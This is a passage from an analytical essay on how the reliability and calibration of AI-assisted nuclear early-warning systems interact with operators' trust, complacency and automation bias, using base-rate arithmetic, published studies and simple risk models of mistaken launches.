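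People make this mistake in other settings. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes an airport scanner that sounds for 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of the scanner's alarms are real. The paper explains that people may get such problems wrong because they don't know the base rate, neglect it when they do, or confuse the chance of an alarm given a threat with the chance of a threat given an alarm.

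The benefit of giving people the right number is less clear. Du and colleagues had 60 students steer simulated drones while an imperfect detector warned of people in the drones' photographs. They told some students how often an alert or a silence was correct, some how often the detector caught threats and stayed silent when there were none, and some only its overall success rate. The first group was more willing to leave the photographs unchecked when the detector was silent. But the kind of information made no statistically significant difference to how often students reported a threat after an alert without checking the photographs. Threats appeared in 30% of trials, so the experiment is weak evidence about events that almost never happen.

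The probability on the officer's screen may also be the probability of something other than an attack. A sensor can correctly report a rocket with 99% confidence when no attack is under way. The rocket may be a research rocket, like the Norwegian one of 1995. The software's training data can cause a similar problem. If developers train the software on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, it will learn a base rate of 50%. When it then gives an event a 99.9% probability of being an attack, that figure is correct only if half of all events are attacks. If one event in a million is really an attack, the same evidence supports a probability of about 0.1%. Engineers can easily correct for this, but only if they know the real base rate.

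Calibration alone does not make a warning useful. If attacks come once in a thousand years, a system that reported a 0.1% chance of attack every year, whatever its sensors detected, would be perfectly calibrated but would never warn anyone.

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two older language models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, to predict from a country's name and a date whether deaths from fighting would escalate, meaning rise by more than 30% in the next 30 days. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it was right 96% of the time but missed all five escalations. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that the English-language press rarely covers. A simple statistical model that used recent patterns of violence and no country names did better overall than either. Both language models did worse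 overall when Nemkova added recent counts of violent events to the prompts, so a lack of data does not seem to explain the failure.

### Why nobody can test calibration on real attacks

To check whether a forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, someone has to collect many of them and count the outcomes, as weather services do every day. A warning system's record contains only days without a nuclear attack, so engineers can check whether its low probabilities were justified but not whether a report of 70% or 98% is accurate.

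Engineers can test parts of a warning system. Other countries' missile tests and space launches show whether satellites detect a real launch, and engineers can also replay old sensor data or simulate an attack. These tests help estimate the probability that the system would detect an attack. But a simulated attack contains only what its designers expect an enemy to do, and a test launch of one missile does not look like a large attack by an enemy that is jamming radars.

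People tend to overestimate what a clean record proves about false alarms. Suppose a new system runs for ten years without one. If false alarms arrive at random at a steady rate of *f* a year, the chance of seeing none in ten years is *e* to the power of −10*f*. This falls to 5% when *f* is about 0.3. So ten clean years rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3 a year, or roughly one every three years. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* years without an event, the 95% upper limit on its yearly rate is about 3/*n*.

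A crew that has seen no false alarms in ten years can't confidently rule out a true rate of about three a decade. At that rate, if attacks came once in a thousand years, only about one alarm in 300 would be real. To show from experience alone that a system raises no more than one false alarm a century, its owners would need 300 years without one. They would need about 3,000 to show that its alarms were more likely real than false in peacetime. A major software update could also change the rate, making the earlier years a poor guide to the new version.

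*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns against concluding that a drug is safe because a trial detected no harm, and advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. The same question applies to warning systems. NORAD kept no records of computer failures before June 1980, so the lack of recorded failures before then does not show that its computers were reliable.

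The base rate is just as uncertain. No country has attacked the United States with nuclear missiles in the 66 years since the Thule radar started work. By the rule of three, this only puts the yearly rate of attacks below about 4.5%. The quiet system's alarm would be 82% likely to be real at that rate, but 1% likely if attacks came once in 10,000 years. The historical record fits both attack rates, so a warning system that uses a base rate has to get it from someone's judgment. Two competent teams could build the same sensors and software and, using different base rates, give officers very different probabilities for the same alarm.

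### How AI confidence holds up in unfamiliar conditions

A nuclear attack would be unlike anything in a warning system's operating record. Horowitz and colleagues note that systems built from hand-written rules, which nuclear forces have used for decades, often perform poorly in novel situations. Many researchers expect AI that learns from data to have the same problem, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

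The best results come from weather forecasting. Early AI weather models gave a single forecast, and Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that these models underestimated how often and by how much temperatures and winds would break records. Newer models forecast a range of possible outcomes with probabilities. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two of them on temperatures over land in 2022 against the main European physics-based system. Heat records occurred about 97% as often as Google's WeatherNext 2 had predicted, which is nearly perfect calibration, but 48% more often than the physics-based system had predicted. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than any outcome in the physics-based system's forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

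In a separate test of four AI models, described in *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) moved the threshold further and further past the old records. The models' advantage over the physics-based system grew for extreme heat but shrank for extreme wind. The study also explains part of the earlier failure. A model that makes a single forecast learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, so even a perfect forecast of that average will seem too low if researchers look only at days that turned out to be extreme. To judge probabilities fairly, they have to include the days when nothing extreme happened.

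AI can therefore stay calibrated somewhat beyond its past experience. But a record heat wave resembles earlier hot days, and a single year brings enough record-breaking weather around the world to test the forecasts. A nuclear attack has no close precedents, and the enemy would be trying to deceive the sensors.

Scoring is difficult even with plenty of outcomes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) attributes conflicting results to researchers' choices of data, models, measures and definitions of an extreme event. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the ranking of some models reversed when they changed only the dataset they treated as the truth.

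Language models, which could help analysts weigh intelligence reports, have been less dependable. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, to answer questions and state their confidence. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were most overconfident on hard questions. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, from the person's sex and a minimum age, their confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%. With 20 years of leeway, they were underconfident, at 80.5% against a true chance of 92%.

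Models that reason at length before they answer did much better on this task. Their average confidence was within a percentage point of their accuracy, while the other models were about 14 points too confident.

Calibration has also improved on harder material. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult academic questions, has a public leaderboard that lists each model's calibration error, roughly the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy. When the exam came out in early 2025, these errors were above 80 percentage points. In late November 2026, the errors listed for the ten highest-scoring models ranged from 20 to 57. The exam's makers had kept only questions that defeated several leading models, so the models tested earliest probably looked worse than they would have on an ordinary set of hard questions. Still, even a 20-point gap is large for someone deciding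 whether a warning given with 90% confidence is real.

Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on mathematics problems to state its confidence before and after it reasons. This training also reduced calibration errors on science and trivia questions, though calibration on unfamiliar material remained difficult.

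These studies make it hard to argue that an AI's confidence always becomes unreliable in new conditions, but none of them tested a missile-warning system. The researchers checked whether confidence was still reliable by comparing it with known outcomes, which the operators of a nuclear warning system do not have.

### The false alarms that get through a filter

Better software could also change which false alarms reach the officer. A good filter would probably remove implausible ones, such as Petrov's five missiles or the jumbled numbers of June 1980. The false alarms that passed the filter would look real to the officer too.

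Suppose the quiet system is the noisy system with such a filter added. In a thousand years the noisy system raises 10,000 false alarms. Suppose 9,990 of them have an obvious flaw and the other ten look just like an attack. Officers reject all the flawed alarms and believe half of the convincing ones, so they act on five in 10,000, and the acted-on share is 0.05%. In the quiet system, the filter removes the 9,990 flawed alarms. Officers see only the ten convincing ones and again believe five, so the acted-on share is 50%.

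The share has risen a thousandfold, although the officers trust the machine no more than before and take the same total number of mistaken actions. Someone who looked only at the share might wrongly conclude that the new software had made the officers complacent.

Screening baggage for weapons shows a related effect. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* describes how, as automation improves, fewer operators take on more responsibility for harder final decisions. These decisions are harder because the machine handles the easy cases.

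The filter can also mislead an officer who reasons carefully but does not know how it works. With the noisy system, only one false alarm in a thousand passes the officer's check for obvious flaws, so when an alarm passes, the chance that the attack is real rises from 0.01% to about 9%. With the quiet system, the software has already made the same check, so the chance is about 9% when the alarm appears and stays there if the officer repeats the check and finds nothing wrong. An officer who treated the repeated check as new evidence would put the chance at about 99%.

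Filtering out false alarms makes the remaining ones harder to judge only if the software checks for the same flaws as the officer. Software that compared NORAD's screens with direct data from the sensors could have rejected the November 1979 alarm at once, even though it was one of the most convincing of the Cold War. A filter that uses evidence officers cannot easily check themselves may remove convincing false alarms as readily as crude ones, so the remaining alarms need not be harder to judge.

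A filter that rejects alarms because they look implausible can also reject real attacks. If it discards every report of five missiles because a first strike should involve hundreds, it will also discard a real attack with five missiles. The detection probability would then be close to 1 for the large attack that planners expect and close to 0 for a small one, and years without an attack would not reveal this difference.

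## When fewer false alarms can mean more danger

A short formula shows when a better warning system increases the total danger from false alarms. If *f* is the false-alarm rate and *c* is the acted-on share, the number of mistaken actions per year is:

*M* = *f* × *c*

An action can be anything from starting a bomber's engines to firing missiles, as long as *c* refers to the same action throughout. In most of the examples below, the action is a nuclear launch.

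This simple model is new, but its parts come from earlier work. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) multiplies the yearly rate at which a country falsely believes it is under nuclear attack by the chance that it then strikes. Its formula doesn't make that chance depend on the rate. The idea that the two are linked comes from research on warnings in general. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) combined a model of a warning system's signals with a model of how people respond to them, given what they remember of earlier alerts.

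### The break-even point

Suppose an old system raises 100 false alarms a year and people act on one in 100,000 of them. Then *M* is 0.001, or one mistaken launch every 1,000 years on average. Its replacement raises one false alarm every ten years. If people act on one in 50 of these, *M* is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, or one mistaken launch every 500 years, so the new system doubles the danger. If they act on one in 1,000, *M* is 0.0001, and the new system is ten times safer.

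The false-alarm rate fell by a factor of 1,000 in both cases. For *M* to rise, the acted-on share had to grow by a larger factor than that, from one in 100,000 to more than one in 100. In general, the new system is more dangerous only if:

*c*(new) / *c*(old) > *f*(old) / *f*(new)

Even in the safer case, people were a hundred times as likely to act on each false alarm as they had been before.

A thousandfold increase in the share of false alarms that people act on is more plausible when that share starts out tiny. People who see 100 false alarms a year may dismiss nearly all of them by habit, and that habit could disappear completely. If the old crews had already acted on one false alarm in ten, the share could grow at most tenfold.

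### A limit that holds whatever people do

People cannot act on more than all of the false alarms, so *c* is never greater than 1 and *M* is never greater than *f*. A new system is therefore safer than the old one, however much people trust it, once:

*f*(new) < *f*(old) × *c*(old)

In the example, this means fewer than one false alarm per thousand years. Even a crew that launched at every alarm would then make fewer mistaken launches than the earlier, skeptical crew did.

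Above that rate, whether the new system is more dangerous depends on how often people act on its false alarms. If it raises one false alarm a year, it is more dangerous only if people act on more than one in 1,000. At one false alarm every ten years, the threshold is one in 100, and at one a century, it is one in ten.

The limit supports the view that better systems are safer, but engineers could rarely use it to prove that a particular system is safer, because confirming such a low rate from experience would take about 3,000 years. The limit is stricter when the old crews were more careful. If they acted on only one false alarm in a million, the new system would have to raise fewer than one false alarm every 10,000 years.

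### Three ways people might respond

For systems that do not meet this limit, it matters how *c* changes as *f* falls.

Under *constant trust*, people act on the same share of false alarms however many there are, so *M* falls in proportion to *f*. People who defend better systems implicitly assume this when they count only the errors. The assumption has some support from driving research. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often with collision warnings that had different false-alarm rates.

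Under *probability matching*, people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* gives the example of someone who thinks answer A is 70% likely to be correct and chooses it 70% of the time, although always choosing it would be correct more often. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found this pattern with alarms. They interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms.

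That share is *a·d* / (*a·d* + *f*), where *a* is the number of attacks per year and *d* is the chance that the system detects one. If people cannot tell a false alarm from a true one, they act on the same share of both, so:

*M* = *f·a·d* / (*a·d* + *f*)

While false alarms far outnumber attacks, *M* stays close to *a·d* and hardly changes. If attacks come once in a thousand years and both systems detect them all, the old system raises 100,000 false alarms for each true one. People act on about one in 100,000 alarms, which gives about one mistaken launch. The new system raises 100 false alarms in the same period, and people act on about one in 101, which again gives about one mistaken launch. People are now about a thousand times as likely to act on an alarm, and this cancels nearly all the benefit of the better system.

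But if people follow probability matching, a better system is never more dangerous. *M* always falls when *f* falls, though very slowly at first. The new system would double the danger only if people responded about twice as readily as matching predicts.

Under a *fixed threshold*, people act only when they think the probability of an attack is at least *t*. While false alarms are frequent, no alarm raises their estimate that high, so *M* is zero. When *f* falls to *a·d*(1 − *t*)/*t*, an alarm raises their estimate to *t* and they begin to act on every one. *M* then jumps from zero to *f* and declines as the system improves further. The jump comes at one false alarm per thousand years with a 50% threshold, and at about one every 53 years with a 5% threshold.

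The table gives the expected number of mistaken launches per million years under each rule, again with one attack per thousand years and perfect detection.

| False alarms | Constant trust (acts on 1 in 100,000) | Probability matching | 50% threshold | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| One a year | 10 | 999 | 0 | 0 |
| One in ten years | 1 | 990 | 0 | 0 |
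| One a century | 0.1 | 909 | 0 | 10,000 |
| One in 1,000 years | 0.01 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One in 10,000 years | 0.001 | 91 | 100 | 100 |

Of the three rules, only the fixed threshold can make a better system more dangerous. Someone with a 5% threshold never launches by mistake when the system raises one false alarm every ten years. When it raises one every hundred years, the same person launches by mistake each time, or 10,000 times per million years.

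A 5% threshold would be reckless for a launch. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) explains the standard rule, which is to act when the probability of the danger exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. In its version of the fable, villagers lose $60 worth of work by running to the flock and $600 worth of sheep if a wolf comes and they stay home, so they should respond to any warning that is more than 10% likely to be true. A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people, so a sensible threshold for launching would be close to 100%. At 99%, the jump comes only when false alarms are as rare as one in 99,000 years, and *M* is then tiny.

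This calculation assumes that people judge the chance of an attack correctly. A president might launch only when an attack seems at least 90% likely, but believe that attacks come once a decade when they actually come once in a thousand years. This president would launch on an alarm once false alarms fell to about one every 90 years. The chance that such an alarm was real would be only about 8%, and *M* would be eleven times as high as with the old system. A high threshold therefore gives much less protection if people overestimate how often attacks occur.

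### How well the rules describe real people

In the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, at least a quarter of the alarms were true, and wrong responses had little consequence for the students. Nobody knows whether people would still match their response rate to the share of true alarms if only one alarm in 100,000 were true.

*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) suggests that people might not match probabilities if they had time to think. In choices with money at stake, people matched even when there was no pattern to discover. But many of them agreed that always choosing the likelier option was better once the researchers described that strategy, and they scored lower on a test of reflective thinking than people who had used it from the start. Matching thus seems to be an intuitive response that deliberation can correct, though it often does not. A duty officer with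 a few minutes to decide may have little chance to deliberate, while a conference of senior officers may have more.

The other 10% or so of the students in the alarm experiment responded in an all-or-none way, which resembles a fixed threshold. A group can also appear to match when each member has a fixed threshold. If officers' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, 9% of them will respond to an alarm that is 9% likely to be real.

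The danger rises fastest when many people have similar thresholds, because a small improvement in the system can then convince them all. Baum and colleagues expect thresholds for using nuclear weapons to differ between countries and individuals and to change with political circumstances. Shared training or software might make these thresholds more alike within one country.

False alarms could also reduce compliance more than matching predicts. Roulston and Smith model compliance with weather warnings using a curve with an adjustable "cry wolf" strength, though they say the true relationship is poorly understood. A similar curve for nuclear alarms could set *c* equal to the square of the share of true alarms. An alarm that was 10% likely to be real would lead to action 1% of the time. As the system improved, *M* would rise until half of all alarms were true, and then fall.

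On this curve, people who strongly distrust a noisy system can lose the most doubt when it improves. Yet even at its peak, *M* would be only one in 4,000 years, half of what matching gives for the same system. Improvement would make these people more dangerous than before, but still safer than people who matched.

### Why the jump comes sooner in a crisis

In a severe crisis, an attack is more likely, so even a less reliable warning system can convince people that one is under way. If the chance of an attack is 1% a week, an alarm means a 50% chance of a real attack when the system raises about one false alarm every two years. In ordinary times, the system would have to raise only one every thousand years for an alarm to mean the same.

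Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, take one US-Russian crisis in 50 years as the most likely rate and assume that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. With one three-week crisis every 50 years, a president with a 50% threshold would behave as follows:

| False alarms | Would the president believe an alarm during the crisis? | Average time between mistaken launches |
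|---|---|---|
| Ten a year | No (5% likely to be real) | None expected |
| One in two years | Yes (51%) | About 1,700 years |
| One a century | Yes (98%) | About 87,000 years |

The middle system is the most dangerous because it is reliable enough for the president to believe it but still wrong about half the time. This is the clearest case in which a more reliable system could be more dangerous, even without complacency or mistakes in reasoning.

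The same president would ignore a real attack reported by the noisiest system. With the middle system, the expected number of mistaken launches is about equal to the number of correct responses to real attacks. This trade is worse if launching before the warheads arrive has little value, which may be the case because submarines could retaliate later.

Crises can also increase both parts of *M* at once. Baum and colleagues argue that some kinds of false alarm are more common when tensions are high and that leaders are then more likely to act on them. Multiplying the long-term averages of *f* and *c* would therefore underestimate the danger. In the main version of Barrett and colleagues' model, rare crises account for about half of the total risk.

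### Models of inadvertent nuclear war

In an *inadvertent nuclear war*, a country mistakenly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Researchers began to model this danger after NORAD's false alarms. Marsh (1985) modeled the American missile warning system in a thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data to estimate that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. They assumed that both superpowers would adopt *launch on warning*, a policy of being ready to launch before any enemy warhead lands. They did not estimate how often such crises occur.

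Barrett and colleagues built on both studies to estimate a yearly risk. They treat false alarms as random events that occur at a steady average rate. An alarm leads to war only if officers pass it up through all three levels of conference and the country's leaders then decide to launch. In *M* = *f* × *c*, the acted-on share is the product of the chances at each step.

They had some data for the early steps. Each year from 1977 to 1983, the United States held 43 to 255 missile display conferences on possible threats and either two threat assessment conferences or none. They assume that Russia's system works in much the same way and that these rates have not changed much since.

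They had almost no data for the last step, the chance that leaders would launch in response to a false alarm. They knew of only one false alarm that had led a president to consider launching, the one caused by a Norwegian rocket in 1995, and Russia did not launch. From this case, their formula gives an average chance of one in three that leaders would launch in response to another such alarm in calm times. They had no cases from a crisis, so they treated every chance from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, which gives an average of one in two.

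The resulting average risk of inadvertent war is about 2% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. Much of this comes from the assumptions about leaders, and the paper advises giving more weight to the ranges and trends than to any specific number.

When Barrett and colleagues lowered the false-alarm rate in their model, the risk fell by less than the rate did. Growing trust did not cause this, though it resembles the effect that Nina Miller describes. The researchers estimate the chance that officers will pass an alarm up to the top level from the number of past alarms that stopped lower down. If officers have stopped 30 alarms and passed none up, the formula puts the average chance for the next one at one in 32. If they have stopped only 15, it is one in 17. The officers in the model behave the same way when there are fewer alarms, but the researchers have less evidence that they are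 careful, so they assume a higher chance that each one will be passed up.

The model also shows how *c* can depend on time as well as trust. Crews are assumed to take a few minutes, on average, to resolve an alarm. If the average is 3.5 minutes, about 40% of alarms will still be unresolved after 3.25 minutes, the model's most likely decision time for an American president who faces a submarine attack during a crisis. After 16 minutes, only about 1% will be unresolved. When the researchers assumed that both countries had moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median yearly risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3%, although the number of alarms stayed the same. Software that helped crews resolve alarms faster could similarly reduce *c*, even if crews trusted the software more.

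Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a later study of the same risk, casts doubt on the idea that bad equipment makes leaders cautious. It reports that by November 2015 Russia had only one working early-warning satellite. Russian leaders knew this, but they feared that an American first strike could destroy their forces, so they would not necessarily give up launch on warning. Citing other analysts, Barrett suggests that the network's decline might make a launch on a mistaken warning more likely. If so, *f* would rise without a matching fall in *c*, and better satellites would make everyone safer.

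### What the formula leaves out

*M* counts only mistaken actions, so a system that never warned anyone would get the best possible score, zero. Designers usually try hard to avoid missing dangers. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that they set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation from normal, which produces many false alarms and makes people respond less.

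Suppose less sensitive settings lowered *f* but also cut the detection probability from 99% to 90%. If attacks came once in a thousand years, the system would miss one extra attack about every 11,000 years. In the safer of the two opening examples, the new system prevents ten mistaken launches over the same period. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

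If missed attacks also count, a more reliable system makes warnings far more useful to people who use probability matching, even though it barely reduces their mistaken launches. They would respond to only one real attack in 100,000 with the old system, but to one in 11 with a system that raises one false alarm a century.

The formula also treats a response as all or nothing. In June 1980, the Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines in response to warnings that its officers doubted. People need much less evidence for this precaution than for a launch, so each kind of response has its own *c* and its own *M*. With a threshold of one in 10,000, people would take the precaution once false alarms fell to about ten a year. A better system might therefore lead people to raise alert levels more often long before it affected the risk of a launch.

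Raised alerts matter because other countries can see them. A false alarm could lead one country to prepare its forces. A second country could take this as a sign of an attack and prepare its own, which the first could then see as proof that its alarm was real.

Suppose one country has a false alarm every ten years and raises its alert level after half of them, and one in 20 of those alerts causes a false alarm in the other country. The second country would have an extra false alarm only once every 400 years, but it would come during real military activity that made it believable. Adding up a separate *M* for each country would miss this connection.

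Trust also changes over time, while the formula uses an average. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* describes a model of flood warnings in which people's trust rises and falls with the system's recent successes and failures. If false alarms happened once every ten years on average, about three-quarters of missile warning officers would finish a three-year tour without experiencing one.

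The hardest problem is that nobody has measured *c* for a nuclear launch. The seven yearly totals that Barrett and colleagues use add up to 999 conferences on possible threats, and none ended in a launch. By the rule of three, this shows only that the share ending in a launch was probably below one in 333. Showing that it was below one in 100,000, as in the opening example, would require about 300,000 false alarms without a launch, which would take some 2,100 years at the same pace.

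A more reliable system would make it even harder to measure the share of false alarms that people act on. With one false alarm every ten years, it would take about 1,500 years in which people dismissed every false alarm to rule out that they act on one in 50, the share that made the new system twice as dangerous as the old one.

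## How reliability changes what operators do

Nobody has measured how often people would act on a false nuclear alarm, but psychologists have studied how people respond to other machines' mistakes for more than thirty years, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. Their standard account is that a good record raises an operator's trust in a machine, the operator then checks it less, and unchecked errors go uncaught. Nina Miller's argument holds only if all three steps apply to someone who has just received an alarm.

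### Wrong advice and missed problems

*Compliance* is acting when a warning system sounds an alarm, and *reliance* is staying at ease when it is silent. An officer who complies too readily will follow wrong advice and act on a false alarm, which psychologists call an *error of commission*. An officer who relies on the system too heavily will overlook a real attack that it failed to detect, which they call an *error of omission*.

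Most studies of complacency measure omissions. Participants watch a simulated system alongside an automated monitor, and researchers count how many failures the participants notice when the monitor does not report them. A false attack warning is a different problem, because everyone has already noticed the alarm and the officer has to look for evidence against it. Omission experiments can show that trust reduces checking, but not how many people would obey a false alarm.

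Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the effects of missing advice and wrong advice. Participants ran a simulated environmental control system, some of them with a decision aid, which is software that recommends a diagnosis or an action. After being right for several trials, the aid unexpectedly gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. People who got no advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Experiments in which the aid only fails to give advice may therefore understate the danger from a false alarm.

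### From a good record to less checking

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people perform worse. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine detected a constant share were much worse at catching its misses than those for whom the share changed.

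Some people in the constant condition had a routine that performed poorly throughout. Steady performance seems to have made people complacent even when it was not especially good. If so, a crew could become complacent about a mediocre warning system that behaves the same way every day. This fits Kania's worry about habit better than Miller's worry about reliability.

The complacency disappeared when participants had nothing to do except watch for malfunctions. This is reassuring about missile warning crews on a quiet shift, since watching is their main job. During an alarm, though, they also have to make calls, work through checklists and brief commanders, all of which competes with checking the evidence.

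*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) provides the clearest support for the whole chain. In two experiments, people monitored a simulated aviation display while flying by hand. The second experiment also tested whether they could detect a single failure across three sessions. Trust rose as the system became more reliable, and monitoring got worse as trust rose. With a highly reliable system, monitoring kept declining as people gained experience, and it declined most on mentally demanding tasks. Bailey and Scerbo later published two studies of the same questions in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (2007). These experiments measured omissions, so they show how reliability affects checking but not compliance with alarms.

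According to slides from a 2021 presentation that the National Academies published, the trust people express in a machine is often only weakly correlated with how much they actually depend on it, and researchers should not use one as a stand-in for the other. People may also differ in how prone they are to complacency. MITRE's *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) describes a questionnaire that psychologists developed in the early 1990s to measure this.

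*Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 study, notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect machine is. One explanation is that they expect machines to be perfect, so each error lowers their confidence disproportionately. A single visible mistake by a warning system might then undo much of the trust it had earned over years.

Nor is checking less always a mistake. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) describes models in which people's attention to information depends on how valuable it is and how much effort it takes to get. In a simple version, a check is worthwhile if:

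*p* × *L* > *k*

Here *p* is the chance that the machine is wrong this time, *L* is the loss that a check would prevent, and *k* is the time or effort a check takes. Suppose an uncaught error wastes 50 minutes and a check takes one minute. If the machine errs once in 20 times, a check saves 2.5 minutes on average, so it is worth making. If the machine errs once in 100 times, a check isn't worth making, because it saves half a minute on average and takes a full minute.

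The same rule nearly always favors checking a nuclear alarm, because even the quiet system's alarms would usually be false in an ordinary year and the loss from a mistaken launch would be enormous. But the system is very unlikely to be missing an attack in any particular hour of silence, so an officer could sensibly relax while it is silent and still examine every alarm closely. Miller's argument holds only if the relaxed habits carry over to how officers handle alarms.

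### Following a machine against better evidence

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on wrong advice, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it most fully. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

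Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. A student who checked them could therefore have avoided every error.

The table shows the average number of correct responses per student. Students without the aid received no instructions, so their score of about 6 on the wrong-instruction events is their total minus their scores on the other 94 events.

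| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which its instruction was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

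They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. Its instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students' average estimate was about 82%. Moderate distrust was evidently not enough to make most of them look at the gauges. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors of both kinds. The role of perceived reliability is harder to interpret, because the correlations link higher estimates of the aid's error rate with fewer mistakes, but Skitka's discussion describes the opposite relationship.

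Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave about five more correct responses than those without it. The published abstract says that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. On average, the aid added 0.13 correct responses for each event it got right and subtracted 0.52 for each event it got wrong. If students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong on about 20% of events, or 80% reliable. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a similar threshold, below which aids that are less than about 70% to 75% reliable may leave people worse off than no aid.

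This calculation counts every error equally, so it supports the opposing view only where errors do similar harm. That can be true of a missed gauge reading and a wrongly pressed button in a game, but correctly dismissing hundreds of nuclear alarms does not make up for one mistaken launch.

#### Failing to look, or looking and disbelieving

A student who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and decided to believe the computer. To test these explanations, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, knowing how often the computer and the gauges were right.

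On average they favored neither source. They usually followed whichever was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. In a similar study, 69 students imagined a car whose computer and gauges disagreed, and showed no overall preference. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they fail to check other evidence, not because they see it and discount it.

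The choices were hypothetical and the reliability of each source was written out, so they are weak evidence about decisions under pressure. But the explanation fits November 1979, when officers with direct sensor data quickly rejected the attack warning while Brzezinski, by Robert Gates's account, believed it. If Skitka is right, a trusted system is most dangerous for people who would have to look for contrary evidence.

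#### Pilots and two-person crews

Professionals have made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which airline pilots received a false message about an engine fire during a simulated flight. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

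In a separate study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists.

The false fire message resembles a false attack warning more closely than an unannounced gauge reading does, because the alarm was prominent and contrary evidence was available. But an airliner can usually survive shutting down one engine as a precaution, while ignoring a real fire could destroy it, so the decision is more like ordering bomber crews to start their engines than ordering a launch. The pilots in the experiment also did not follow their own sincere views about checking, which is why an officer's assurance that he or she would check first is weak evidence.

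Skitka tested whether a second person would catch such errors by having 144 students work alone or in pairs on a shorter version of the flight task. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.25 of the wrong instructions, and having a partner did not significantly change how many they followed or how many events they missed. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction did not help either, but explaining automation bias to students beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

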